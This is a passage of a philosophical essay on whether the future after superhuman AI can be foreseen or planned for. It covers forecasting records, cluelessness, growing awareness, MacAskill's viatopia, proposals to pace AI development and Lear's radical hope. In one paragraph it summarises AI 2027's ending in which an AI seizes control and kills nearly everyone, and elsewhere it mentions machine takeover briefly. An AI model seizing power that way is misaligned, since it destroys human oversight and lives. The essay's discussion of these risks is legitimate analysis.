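Bostrom replies that much would survive this. Pleasure doesn't need a further purpose, and neither does a rich experience, such as understanding a beautiful proof. People could pursue activities for the sake of the activities themselves. They could also adopt goals that require effort, as a golfer does when she uses a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Other people can also give us reasons to do things that no machine could do for us. If a man's grandmother wants him to sing at her birthday, for example, a robot with a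 better voice can't take his place.

The grandmother is the most persuasive of these cases, because the need is real and only her grandson can meet it. But the answers depend on people remaining recognisably human, and in Bostrom's world they could redesign their own minds. Someone who feared boredom could remove her capacity to feel it. Present tastes are a poor guide to what she would then find worth doing, because that would depend on what she had become.

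Like Egan, Bostrom describes how people live and says very little about the superhuman minds that make that life possible. He also assumes that the political problems are already solved, so *Deep Utopia* offers no evidence about whether they would be. The book does give some specific reasons to doubt that life in a solved world would be empty.

### Accounts of the approach

Other writers describe the years leading up to superhuman intelligence, for which they have more evidence. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity". He claimed that the takeoff had already started and that it was so far "much less weird" than it seemed it should be. He argued that people adapt, so wonders soon become routine and then expected, and that exponential growth looks flat in hindsight even though it looks vertical in advance.

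Altman expected systems that could work out new ideas to arrive in 2026, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture that May is at least one example. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. This is probably right if things go well, but people also did these things in 1530. The prediction leaves out who would govern people in the 2030s and how they would earn a living. Altman also sells the technology, which gives him a reason to reassure the public. His observation may still be correct about the systems of 2025, but people directed those systems, and Vinge's claim was about minds that had surpassed people.

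*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, tells a detailed story about an invented company, OpenBrain. The company uses its AI models to speed up its own research and has a superhuman model by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep control, though a very small group holds most of it. In the other, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 and fills its world with creatures bred from humans, who sit in imitation offices and approve of everything they see.

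Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting gave him some claim to attention. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a story about the next five years that anticipated limits on exports of AI chips and models that reason step by step. He stopped at 2026 and hoped that readers' comments would help him write about 2027 and after. A single success that people noticed afterwards is modest evidence of forecasting skill, but it shows that someone could foresee a good deal about the approach to superhuman intelligence.

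In early 2026, the project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. By its measures, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on track. At a constant 65%, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, which moves the arrival of superhuman AI to the middle of 2029. This conversion is rough because progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over the research, so an early delay might shrink or grow later. The project was also grading its own predictions, and those for 2025 cover the most ordinary part of the story, so the grades can't show whether either ending is plausible.

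Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that AI will cause a sharp break with the past. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which transformed the world slowly. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely used. They expect safety rules and slow-moving organisations to delay the later stages even if the methods improve quickly. They also expect that much of people's work will become supervising AI.

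If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a forecaster can keep using history as a guide. But the delays they describe come mostly from people, who need time to learn, build trust and change their habits. A firm run entirely by machines might not need as much time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will have strong reasons to stay in charge, and that nobody has to hand over control merely because a system is capable. This seems true of any single cautious organisation, but it is less certain when many organisations compete.

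People from both sides later jointly wrote "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until something much stronger exists, and that this stronger AI would not be normal if people built and deployed it soon. Their main dispute is therefore about whether and when that will happen.

### How long-range forecasts have fared

People have not often been right about the distant future, which is a reason to have less confidence in all these writers. In 2022, Arb Research, a small research firm commissioned by Karnofsky, checked the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made outside their fiction. It collected several hundred predictions, marked them as right, wrong or too vague to judge, and rated their difficulty. Of the predictions it could mark clearly, Asimov and Clarke got a little under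 half right, and Heinlein got about a quarter.

Karnofsky thought this record was "fine". It is hard to know what to compare it with, since anyone can score well by making safe predictions, such as that nobody will live on Jupiter. Some predictions are also hard to grade, such as Heinlein's 1950 claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door and would be ours when we paid for it. The software engineer Dan Luu found Arb's approach too generous. He graded a different group of futurists himself and concluded that most had been right less than about a tenth of the time. The gap between these results is probably due as much to the graders' standards as to the futurists' skill.

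Forecasters may do better on some subjects than on others. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 the engineer Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications, which had the steadiest trends to extrapolate.

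Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions, published a more careful study with three colleagues in 2023. It used forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and generalists estimated the probability that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and his colleagues chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave long-range forecasting a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders.

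Forecasts about 25 years ahead can therefore be informative. But few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any 25 years, so someone who always predicted that a country would not acquire them would usually have been right. The specialists did better at identifying the likely exceptions because they knew which governments had reactors, enemies and a reason to want a bomb. A forecaster who considers superhuman minds has no comparable set of known candidates to start from.

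All of this evidence predates superhuman intelligence. Asimov, Kahn and Tetlock's specialists were predicting what people would do, and people later judged their predictions. Their record would remain a useful guide if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but it might stop being one when Vinge expected our models to fail. We can't use it to tell who is right, because both sides would expect the years before then to look much the same.

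## Does planning still work if the outcome cannot be imagined?

People have to decide what to do about superhuman intelligence before they find out whether Vinge was right about it. A sceptic might argue that if he was right, there is nothing useful to decide:

1. We cannot foresee life after superhuman intelligence.
2. If we cannot foresee it, we cannot tell which present actions would make it better.
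3. Planning for it is worthwhile only if we can tell.
4. Therefore planning for it is pointless.

In the 1998 exchange, Bostrom wrote that if we really accepted the unpredictability claim, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because we could not anticipate what our actions would lead to. This shows how strong the claim is, but not that it is false, since a diagnosis can be correct even if it means that treatment is pointless.

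Others were more worried about the effect on people who believed the claim. Sandberg thought it made many of them feel helpless, because they saw the change as all-powerful and inevitable. Broderick warned that people who put off thinking about the subject because it seemed too frightening or silly would lose their chance to influence the outcome. Vinge did not want anyone to give up either. He called speculation a matter of life and death if the change was slow, and he recommended comparing scenarios to learn which signs to watch for. For example, if programmers began to treat their largest systems more like animals than machines, he would take it as a sign that superhuman intelligence was coming. Such signs help people judge whether and when it will arrive, but not which actions would improve what follows.

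### Ranking without imagining

A lifeguard who sees a child drowning cannot foresee the child's life, but he can tell that rescuing her is better, because most people's lives are worth living. In the second premise, the sceptic treats imagining an outcome and ranking it as the same ability, but the lifeguard only needs to rank the outcomes.

The same reasoning applies to human extinction. Suppose an action lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If extinction has a value of zero and the futures the action saves have an average value of *V*, the action is worth 0.01 × *V*. Nobody has to picture these futures to do the calculation, and they can all be as strange as Vinge expected.

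But *V* has to be positive. If half the futures are worth +100 and the other half −40, *V* is 30 and the action is worth 0.3. If the bad half are worth −120 instead, *V* is −10, and preventing extinction does more harm than good on average. A planner therefore needs some idea of how often futures go badly and how bad they get. *V* can be positive even if near-best futures are as rare as "No Easy Eutopia" suggests, because a decent future is better than none.

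*V* is also the average value of only the futures that this action saves. If humanity survives only because a general seizes power and stops a war, the futures he saves may be worse than those of a world that was never in danger. Setting extinction at zero assumes that nothing of value would follow it. If another species would eventually settle the same planets, the planner would have to compare its future with ours.

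### Cluelessness

A lifeguard who saves a child can't rule out that the child will have a descendant who starts a war. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and Adolf Hitler is her distant descendant. Almost any act changes when other people meet and conceive children, and therefore who will live in the distant future. The effects that someone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that we have hardly any idea which acts have the best consequences overall.

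Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher, replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) that many of these cases pose no problem for decision-making. Saving the child might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might letting her drown, and the lifeguard has no reason to think one more likely than the other. The two possibilities cancel out, so he can decide based on the life he can foresee saving.

Greaves thought that other cases were much harder. Paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, which may change the size of the population. A larger population could be good in the long run because of economic growth, or bad, perhaps because of pollution. These reasons are different in kind, so they don't cancel by symmetry, and it is unclear how anyone should weigh them.

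Plans for superhuman intelligence usually resemble the mosquito net example, because there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. Publishing the method might prevent a machine from taking over. It might also give a dictator more obedient machines, or reassure a company enough that it builds something more dangerous than it otherwise would. The researcher has an argument for each effect, so she can't just treat them as equally likely, as she might if she knew nothing.

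### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The researcher can at least list her worries, but Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* deals with possibilities that a person hasn't thought to list. They count someone as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or thinking further. In their example, a cactus called the prickly pear is spreading out of control in 1920s Australia, and a conservationist considers releasing a moth that eats it. She considers that the moth might or might not eat the cactus, but not that it might eat native plants instead. The real moth did destroy the cactus. Australians were less lucky with the cane toad, which they released in 1935 to eat beetles and which became a pest.

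Awareness can grow in two ways. In expansion, someone thinks of a possibility that was not on her list, such as the moth becoming a pest. In refinement, she divides a possibility that was already on it. For example, someone who has imagined only one kind of utopia might realise that its citizens could either have chosen their way of life or have had their preferences engineered, and that the difference matters to her.

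*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for how beliefs should change when someone discovers a possibility they had not considered. One of its examples is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might sink, turn back or reach India, but could not have considered discovering a new continent. Under the rule, people should lower the probability of each old possibility by the same proportion to make room for the new one.

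Suppose that in 2008 a forecaster has thought only of utopias and dystopias, and gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The next year she reads Yudkowsky's essay and gives weirdtopias a probability of 1/4. She splits the remaining 3/4 in the same ratio as before, so utopia falls to 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 and dystopia to 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Dystopia is still twice as likely as utopia. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it runs ordinary Bayesian learning backwards. If she later ruled out weirdtopias, Bayes's rule would take her back to 1/3 and 2/3.

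The proportional rule seems reasonable when the new idea has no bearing on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson show in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it often does. You see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work, and you conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Then somebody points out that it is nearly your birthday and they could be planning a surprise party. This new possibility should make an affair less likely compared with ordinary friendship, so the ratio between the two old explanations changes. Halpern and Piermont (2020) similarly object in *Dynamic Awareness* that the mere existence of a possibility can be informative about other things.

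Weirdtopia is this kind of idea. The forecaster may have been counting every society that appalled her as a dystopia. If so, she should take the whole 1/4 from dystopia and leave utopia's probability unchanged. To see how much this matters, suppose utopias and weirdtopias are worth +10 and dystopias −10.

| | Before | Proportional rule | All taken from dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utopia** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
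| **Dystopia** | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| **Weirdtopia** | not considered | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Average value** | −3.3 | 0 | +1.7 |

If the average value is *V*, preventing extinction looks harmful in the first column, pointless in the second and worthwhile in the third. Both the new idea and the choice of how to make room for it have changed the sign of the result. Another new idea could change it back, for instance if she realised that some of the societies she had counted as utopias were siren worlds.

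### How much to hold back

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help the forecaster in 2008, when she hasn't yet thought of weirdtopias but suspects that her list is incomplete. The rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of outcomes already on her list, but it doesn't determine how probable the missing ones are relative to those. Even in 2009 she has to choose the 1/4 herself, and she could choose 1/100 or 9/10 without breaking the rule.

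People can sometimes estimate how likely they are to be surprised. I. J. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 200 butterflies, ten of which belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is about 10 in 200, or 5%. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers a decision-maker who similarly samples objects one at a time and sometimes comes across one that is new to her. Good's method works because the naturalist has caught many butterflies from the same meadow, so it can't be applied to worlds with superhuman minds, of which nobody has a sample.

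Karni and Vierø (2014) later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things that they cannot now imagine. The economists infer from a person's choices how likely she thinks such a discovery is and what utility she assigns to whatever she might discover. If she gives up a lot to avoid the unknown, they can infer that she dreads it, but not that she is right to dread it.

Steele and Stefánsson represent a person's fear of outcomes she hasn't thought of by adding a column headed "??" to her decision table. They apply this to a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. To use invented numbers, suppose a policy-maker values the proposal at +4 on average if one of the outcomes she has thought of occurs, and values doing nothing at 0. She thinks there is a 20% chance of something she hasn't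 thought of, and values that at −20. The proposal is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8, so she should turn it down, although it looks good in every case she can describe.

Steele and Stefánsson point out that people already do this in ordinary life. They go to film festivals partly to find kinds of film they didn't know existed, and they can still compare going with staying at home. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of swooping magpies. However, regular cyclists know roughly how often odd things happen on the road and how bad they tend to be. The policy-maker's decision depends on her figure of −20. If she had chosen −10, the proposal would have been worth +1.2.

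Philosophers disagree about whether a column like this belongs in the model. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the orthodox Bayesian approach and argues that awareness always grows by drawing finer distinctions. On that view, the forecaster's list in 2008 already included weirdtopia, under "something else". She would still have needed to give "something else" a probability and a value, with little to base them on.

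### The case for suspending judgement

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks she should not have made up the numbers. He is writing for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, and he argues that this aim gives them no justification for preferring any action to any other. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises the argument in three premises. The first is that to prefer one action for its total consequences, we need grounds for expecting that an ideally informed version of ourselves would rank it higher. The second is that we have no such grounds if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. The third is that our understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is too coarse.

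*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), a post written a year earlier, replaces the usual single expected value with the range of values that result from every plausible way of filling in the details a planner doesn't know. Suppose this range puts *V* anywhere from −5 to +20. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth anywhere from −0.05 to +0.2. Because that range includes values on both sides of zero, lowering the risk is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two options aren't equal either. If they were, any small advantage would decide between them, but adding 0.01 to the range still leaves its lower end below zero.

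DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown effects cancel out here as they do for the lifeguard. Not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall doesn't make the good and bad ones exactly balanced. Even if people start out expecting a balance, discovering a new consideration should change what they expect of the ones still missing, so they can no longer expect the effects to cancel. The forecaster's experience with weirdtopia supports him, because she found a whole class of good futures among those she had dismissed and should wonder what else she has misjudged.

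Some people object that we have to choose something anyway. He answers that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason for the choice. They can still decide on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion, which his argument doesn't challenge.

Critics have attacked different parts of the argument. *The Train to Arbitraryland* questions where we should stop trusting our best guesses, since we trust them in ordinary life despite not knowing everything. DiGiovanni puts the limit where comparing actions depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* agrees that cluelessness is a serious problem but would begin with the reasons for and against particular actions rather than estimate the welfare of the whole world. Others say that some actions are obviously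 better than others, so one of the premises must be false. DiGiovanni replies that the total consequences of actions are too complex to compare by intuition.

DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against 0.01 × *V*, since *V* is an average over millions of years that nobody can examine. A more limited reason for the same action still holds. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point also lowers the risk that everyone now alive will die by one point, which avoids 80 million deaths on average. A government that cares about its own citizens can count this in favour of a plan without knowing what will happen in other galaxies. DiGiovanni could accept that, because such a government isn't impartial in his sense. So the sceptic's conclusion holds, at most, for people who judge a plan by everything that will ever follow from it.

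### Keeping options open

A planner who can't tell which future is best may be able to leave the choice to someone who can. Suppose a society is considering an irreversible step, such as letting all its citizens merge into a single mind. The step is worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability, and refusing is worth 0. Taking it today is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If the society can wait until it learns which value is correct, it will take the step only in the good case, so waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Economists have used this kind of argument since the 1970s to explain why a government should be slow to build on wild land. It can build later but can't restore what was there.

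The value of 5 assumes that the people who choose later always judge the step correctly. If they judge it correctly with probability *p*, waiting is worth ½ × *p* × 10 − ½ × (1 − *p*) × 10, which is 10*p* − 5. If they are right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 3. At 50% it is worth nothing, and at 40% it is worth −1, so the society would do better to decide by tossing a coin.

Careful judges could do worse than a coin flip if the good outcome is a weirdtopia that repels them and the bad one looks wonderful because somebody designed it to. The judges also have to care about the answer. If a later ruler wants the merger for his own reasons, he will go ahead in both cases, and the value of waiting falls back to 0. If he would profit only from the bad case, and acts only then, the value is −5.

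Waiting also gives other people time to act. Suppose that, with probability *q*, somebody else imposes the bad version on the society while it is deciding. Waiting is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*, even if the society's own judgement is perfect. This is better than acting at once only if *q* is less than 1/3.

DiGiovanni mentions that a plan to save resources until people understand more might survive his argument, though he doubts it. The calculations above treat the two possible values as known. A planner can't work out how much waiting is worth for possibilities that nobody has conceived, but she can see that it requires later people to be able to judge, willing to act on their judgement and still free to choose.

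### Viatopia

William MacAskill's viatopia is an attempt to describe a society that meets these requirements. Its members are heading for a near-best future without having to know what that future is. He compares them to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. Every generation has had people who were confident they knew the perfect society, and he thinks their descendants could easily see they were wrong. He expects the same to happen to any utopia we design today.

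MacAskill also rejects Kelly's protopia, the policy of solving the most urgent problem and then the next. He notes that Popper had recommended this policy decades earlier. MacAskill thinks the arrival of superhuman intelligence will raise many huge problems at once, and that people will need some way to decide between, for example, speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down so that they can become wiser first.

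His provisional list of what a viatopia needs has two parts. The first is things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as wealth, knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very little risk of catastrophe. He takes the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that any rational person would want, whatever else they wanted. The second part is conditions for choosing well. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily.

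The first part can't make a society good by itself. Huxley's World State in *Brave New World* is rich, peaceful, technically advanced and in no danger of collapse, so it has nearly everything on that list. The goods it lacks are in the second part. If a society's aims are bad, more wealth and technology will help it achieve them, so these goods increase the size of *V* without making it positive.

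The second part is harder to apply. People can't arrange public debate so that better arguments win unless they can tell which arguments are better, and a society that lacked this ability could believe for centuries that it was in viatopia. The conditions also conflict. Stable institutions protect the freedom to choose, but people can't correct a mistake in the design of institutions that nobody can overturn. For example, a constitution that guarantees every mind one vote might look like an excellent safeguard until minds could gain votes by copying themselves.

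One reader of MacAskill's essay proposed that markets could serve this purpose if governments prevented monopolies and taxed companies for the harm they caused. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had developed a related idea with MacAskill, replied that economists' theorems about markets prove less than people think. They show that a perfect market reaches a state where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This could be true of a world where one person lives splendidly and eight billion are miserable. Redistribution could fix this, but then most of the improvement would come from redistribution rather than the market.

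### What cannot wait for better AI

An optimist might leave even the design of viatopia to machines. If people can build superhuman minds that do as they are asked, they can ask those minds how to govern space or treat digital workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), which argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about thirty-one hours. Robert Kennedy, who advised President Kennedy during the crisis, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

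MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems to later AI. They think other problems can't wait, either because they will arise before the machines that could solve them or because the chance to act will have passed by the time those machines exist. Concentration of power is the clearest example. A small group that used early AI to seize control of a country would also decide which questions anyone put to later, wiser machines. Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit from breaking them.

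The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows both the advantage and the weakness of deciding early. Two years before anybody stood on the Moon, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of getting there first, and both agreed that no country could claim it. But the diplomats who wrote the treaty were thinking about rival governments, and lawyers still argue about whether a company may keep what it mines there. If governments signed a treaty on digital minds today, it would probably have larger gaps, because they would know less about the subject than the diplomats of 1967 knew about the Moon.

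This suggests favoring early decisions that prevent one group from deciding everything over those that settle how people should live. A rule that no single official can command an army of robots doesn't depend on what the army might be for. The rule might still be a mistake if an unforeseen threat arose that only a single commander could react to quickly enough. Someone preparing for ten possible problems also has less time for each, and MacAskill and Moorhouse could be wrong about the speed, in which case many of the problems could wait.

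### Calls for a slower pace

A slower transition would leave more time for all of this. Vinge told his critics in 1998 that a slower one would be far safer and that he hoped for it, though he expected the change to be very fast. He most feared an arms race in which two countries spied on each other and took growing risks in the final hours, each convinced that the first to create a superhuman mind would win for good.

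In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

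The harm from delaying superhuman AI is easy to describe without imagining anything strange. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI would soon prevent a third of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of the eight billion people alive. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays. "Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom, 2003) calculates that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. But this calculation assumes that the future is good on average, and DiGiovanni's doubts about *V* apply fully to it.

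A delay also might not lower the risk at all. Researchers would have more time to make AI safe, and governments more time to prepare. But chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress might jump when it ended. Careful companies might obey while reckless ones carried on, which would raise *q* in the earlier calculation. Amodei and Altman also both run leading AI companies, which an agreed pace could protect from competitors. This is a reason to care who sets the pace, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Amodei's first proposal is the easiest to defend, because evaluators inside the companies would help people judge whether to slow down, and a company could remove them if the scheme failed.

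A long enough delay could become a kind of lock-in. An authority enforcing a worldwide limit on AI would have to know what every large computer was doing and be able to switch it off, and a government could use the same powers against its opponents. People might also get used to the limit and never lift it. Vinge considered a future in which people permanently gave up dangerous technology, and joked that the prospect of ten thousand years of legacy software was almost as intimidating as anything else under discussion.

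Lawmakers could make a pause expire unless they voted to renew it, so that each new parliament had to decide again. This would keep the choice open in law, but renewal might become routine. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary three-year measure, and Parliament still renews it every year.

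## Does planning still matter to people who cannot picture the result?

Even if planning for superhuman intelligence works, the people doing it may not see why they should bother. A mason on a medieval cathedral often knew he would die before it was finished, but he had seen other cathedrals and knew what people did in them. If a trustworthy architect had instead told him that the building would be very good for his descendants, in a way nobody could explain to him, he might have been sure that his work would do good and still found it hard to care. This differs from the concern of the sceptic who calls planning pointless because he doubts that the work will do any good.

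### The Crow after the buffalo

The philosopher Jonathan Lear (2006), in *Radical Hope*, wrote about people who were in this position. The Crow lived by hunting buffalo and fighting their neighbours in what is now Montana and Wyoming. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, the Crow were on a reservation, and the American government no longer let tribes make war on each other. According to the Christian Century's review of the book, their chief, Plenty Coups, talked freely to the writer Frank Linderman in 1927 about the years before these changes but had nothing to say about the years since. He told Linderman that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened".

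Lear takes the remark seriously, even though Plenty Coups farmed and repeatedly travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. A Crow warrior used to plant a stick in the ground during a battle and refuse to retreat past it. On the reservation, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but he could not do what the warrior had done, because there were no battles. Even cooking had helped prepare people to hunt or fight. The Crow still cooked, but no longer for that purpose. A Crow woman called Pretty Shield told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

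As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished, that spotted animals like cattle replaced them, and that a storm blew down all but one tree in a forest. A chickadee, a small bird that learns by listening to others, lived in that tree. The elders concluded that white people would take over the plains, and that the Crow would keep some of their land if they listened and learned. The tribe sided with the United States, and Plenty Coups later urged young people to go to school. He was confident that something good lay ahead, though he had no idea what a good life without hunting or war could be. Lear calls this radical hope, meaning hope for a good that people do not yet have the concepts to understand.

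Lear contrasts him with the Sioux leader Sitting Bull, whose followers took up the Ghost Dance, a ritual that was supposed to bring back the buffalo and the dead. They had a clear picture of a good future, which was a return to the past. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Crow's choice looks wise partly in hindsight and didn't protect them from great losses. A treaty of 1851 recognised more than 30 million acres as theirs, and the reservation now covers a little over two million. Lear, however, is defending an attitude, not a prediction. Sherman (2009), in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, reads the book as a study of a people's courage and resilience rather than of anyone's obligations, and people can be courageous even if they don't succeed.

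The case applies only in part, because the Crow expected to remain Crow. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, writes that many of the people survived but that "their culture is gone". This seems too strong. Many Crow still speak their language, and in 1941, more than sixty years after their last sun dance, they learned the dance again from the Shoshone. They could do that because some people still cared about what their grandparents had lost. Someone who hopes for a good future among merging minds can't count on having heirs who care in this way. The future might be good for the minds living in it without being what anyone today had hoped for.

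Plenty Coups also didn't cause the collapse he faced. Radical hope helped him live through something he couldn't prevent. A settler who advised the Crow to hope while shooting their buffalo would have insulted them as well as harmed them. A company deciding whether to build a superhuman mind can still decline, and radical hope gives it no reason to go ahead.

Plenty Coups believed that his dream came from a spiritual power he could trust. For readers who don't share that belief, Lear argues that humans are limited, so it would be odd if we could already conceive of everything good. That is reasonable, but there may also be evils we can't conceive of. The argument shows that an unimaginable good is possible, which makes despair premature but doesn't justify confidence.

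### Strangers who come later

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, offers a motive that depends much less on picturing anything. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), "the afterlife" means other people's lives after one's own death. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most of them would be horrified, though their own lives would be no shorter, and much of what they do would come to seem pointless. This is easiest to believe of someone researching a cancer cure that is sixty years away. Scheffler thinks the same would be true of historians and composers, because they see themselves as adding to something that will continue.

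Part of the horror must come from the violent deaths of people they love. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Nobody has to die early, but the characters still sink into apathy. Most of us carry on quite cheerfully knowing that we will die, so Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

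If he is right, planning matters to people long before it has results. The cancer researcher doesn't need to know how patients will spend their extra time, as long as there are patients in sixty years.

But a novel isn't evidence of how people would behave. In comments published with Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggests that friendship, music and the interest of a hard problem would keep much of their value even if nobody came afterwards. Susan Wolf, another commentator, thinks people might respond by looking after one another. She also asks why an earlier end to humanity should take the meaning out of our lives, when hardly anyone is bothered that humanity will certainly die out one day.

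In both of Scheffler's stories, humans have no successors. Superhuman intelligence might instead leave successors whose values are alien to ours. Suppose that from next year every newborn belongs to a new kind of being that is clever and content, never gets cancer, and hears music only as noise. The cancer researcher's project would be over, but for a happy reason. A composer would have lost her future audience and might well stop. A mathematician might be delighted if the newcomers loved proofs.

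Seana Shiffrin, a third commentator, asks whether we want the particular things we value to last, or want someone to still be around who values things for good reasons. Alien successors could satisfy the second wish without the first, while a machine that turns planets into paperclips would satisfy neither.

The Roman poet Horace boasted that his fame would grow for as long as the priest climbed the Capitol with the silent Vestal. The priests stopped climbing about sixteen centuries ago, but Christian monks copied out his poems even though they thought his gods were demons, and people still read the poems today. Horace was right that later generations would want his work, even though he didn't foresee that their religion would change. That is some comfort to anyone who worries that our successors will have alien values, but the monks were human and had learned Latin, so they had more in common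 with Horace than a superhuman intelligence might have with us.

### Reasons without acquaintance

People often decide how to live by imagining what each option would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this method fails for some of the largest choices. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they tell you that it is wonderful but that no human could understand why. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one would change what you care about. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. If choosing rationally requires assigning a value to each outcome by imagining living through it, you can't make either decision rationally.

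Paul's solution is to ask instead whether you want to find out who you would become. This would be a poor basis for planning everyone's future, because curiosity, though an acceptable reason to risk your own life on something new, is a weak reason to risk other people's lives.

Paul's critics think ordinary reasons can guide such choices more than she allows. Elizabeth Harman argues that we can learn from other people that an experience is worth having, even if we can't learn what it is like. Richard Pettigrew proposes treating the value of the experience as one more uncertainty. If 80% of people like you later rate a change at +10, and the rest rate it at −15, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. Paul objects that someone who decides this way lets statistics replace their own judgment in a very personal choice. Another difficulty is that new vampires may approve of being vampires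 only because the change made them approve.

Both replies depend on people who have already made the change, and nobody has lived after superhuman intelligence. That would be a serious problem if planners were choosing only for themselves, but they are mostly choosing for others. A man who has been blind from birth doesn't know what seeing is like, but he can know that sight would let his daughter do more of what she wants and avoid more of what could hurt her. That gives him a very good reason to pay for an operation that will let her see. His reason would be weaker if the operation also changed what she wanted, because he could no longer appeal to her present aims.

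Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to change their own values. A student might take a music course because she hopes to love a kind of music that now bores her. She starts with a faint idea of what she is missing and understands it better as she learns, so she never has to adopt new values blindly. People might approach a strange future in similar small steps. But the student has a teacher who already loves the music. Humanity would have no such teacher unless the superhuman minds did the teaching, and then people would have to decide whether to trust them.

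### Hoping without a picture

George Orwell thought that pictures of a perfect future did more harm than good. In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published under a pseudonym in December 1943, he wrote that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. He found the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens convincing because Christmas comes only once a year. Heaven, with its gold and endless hymns, usually sounded dull to him, though he thought writers had rarely had trouble describing hell. He compared people who invent utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

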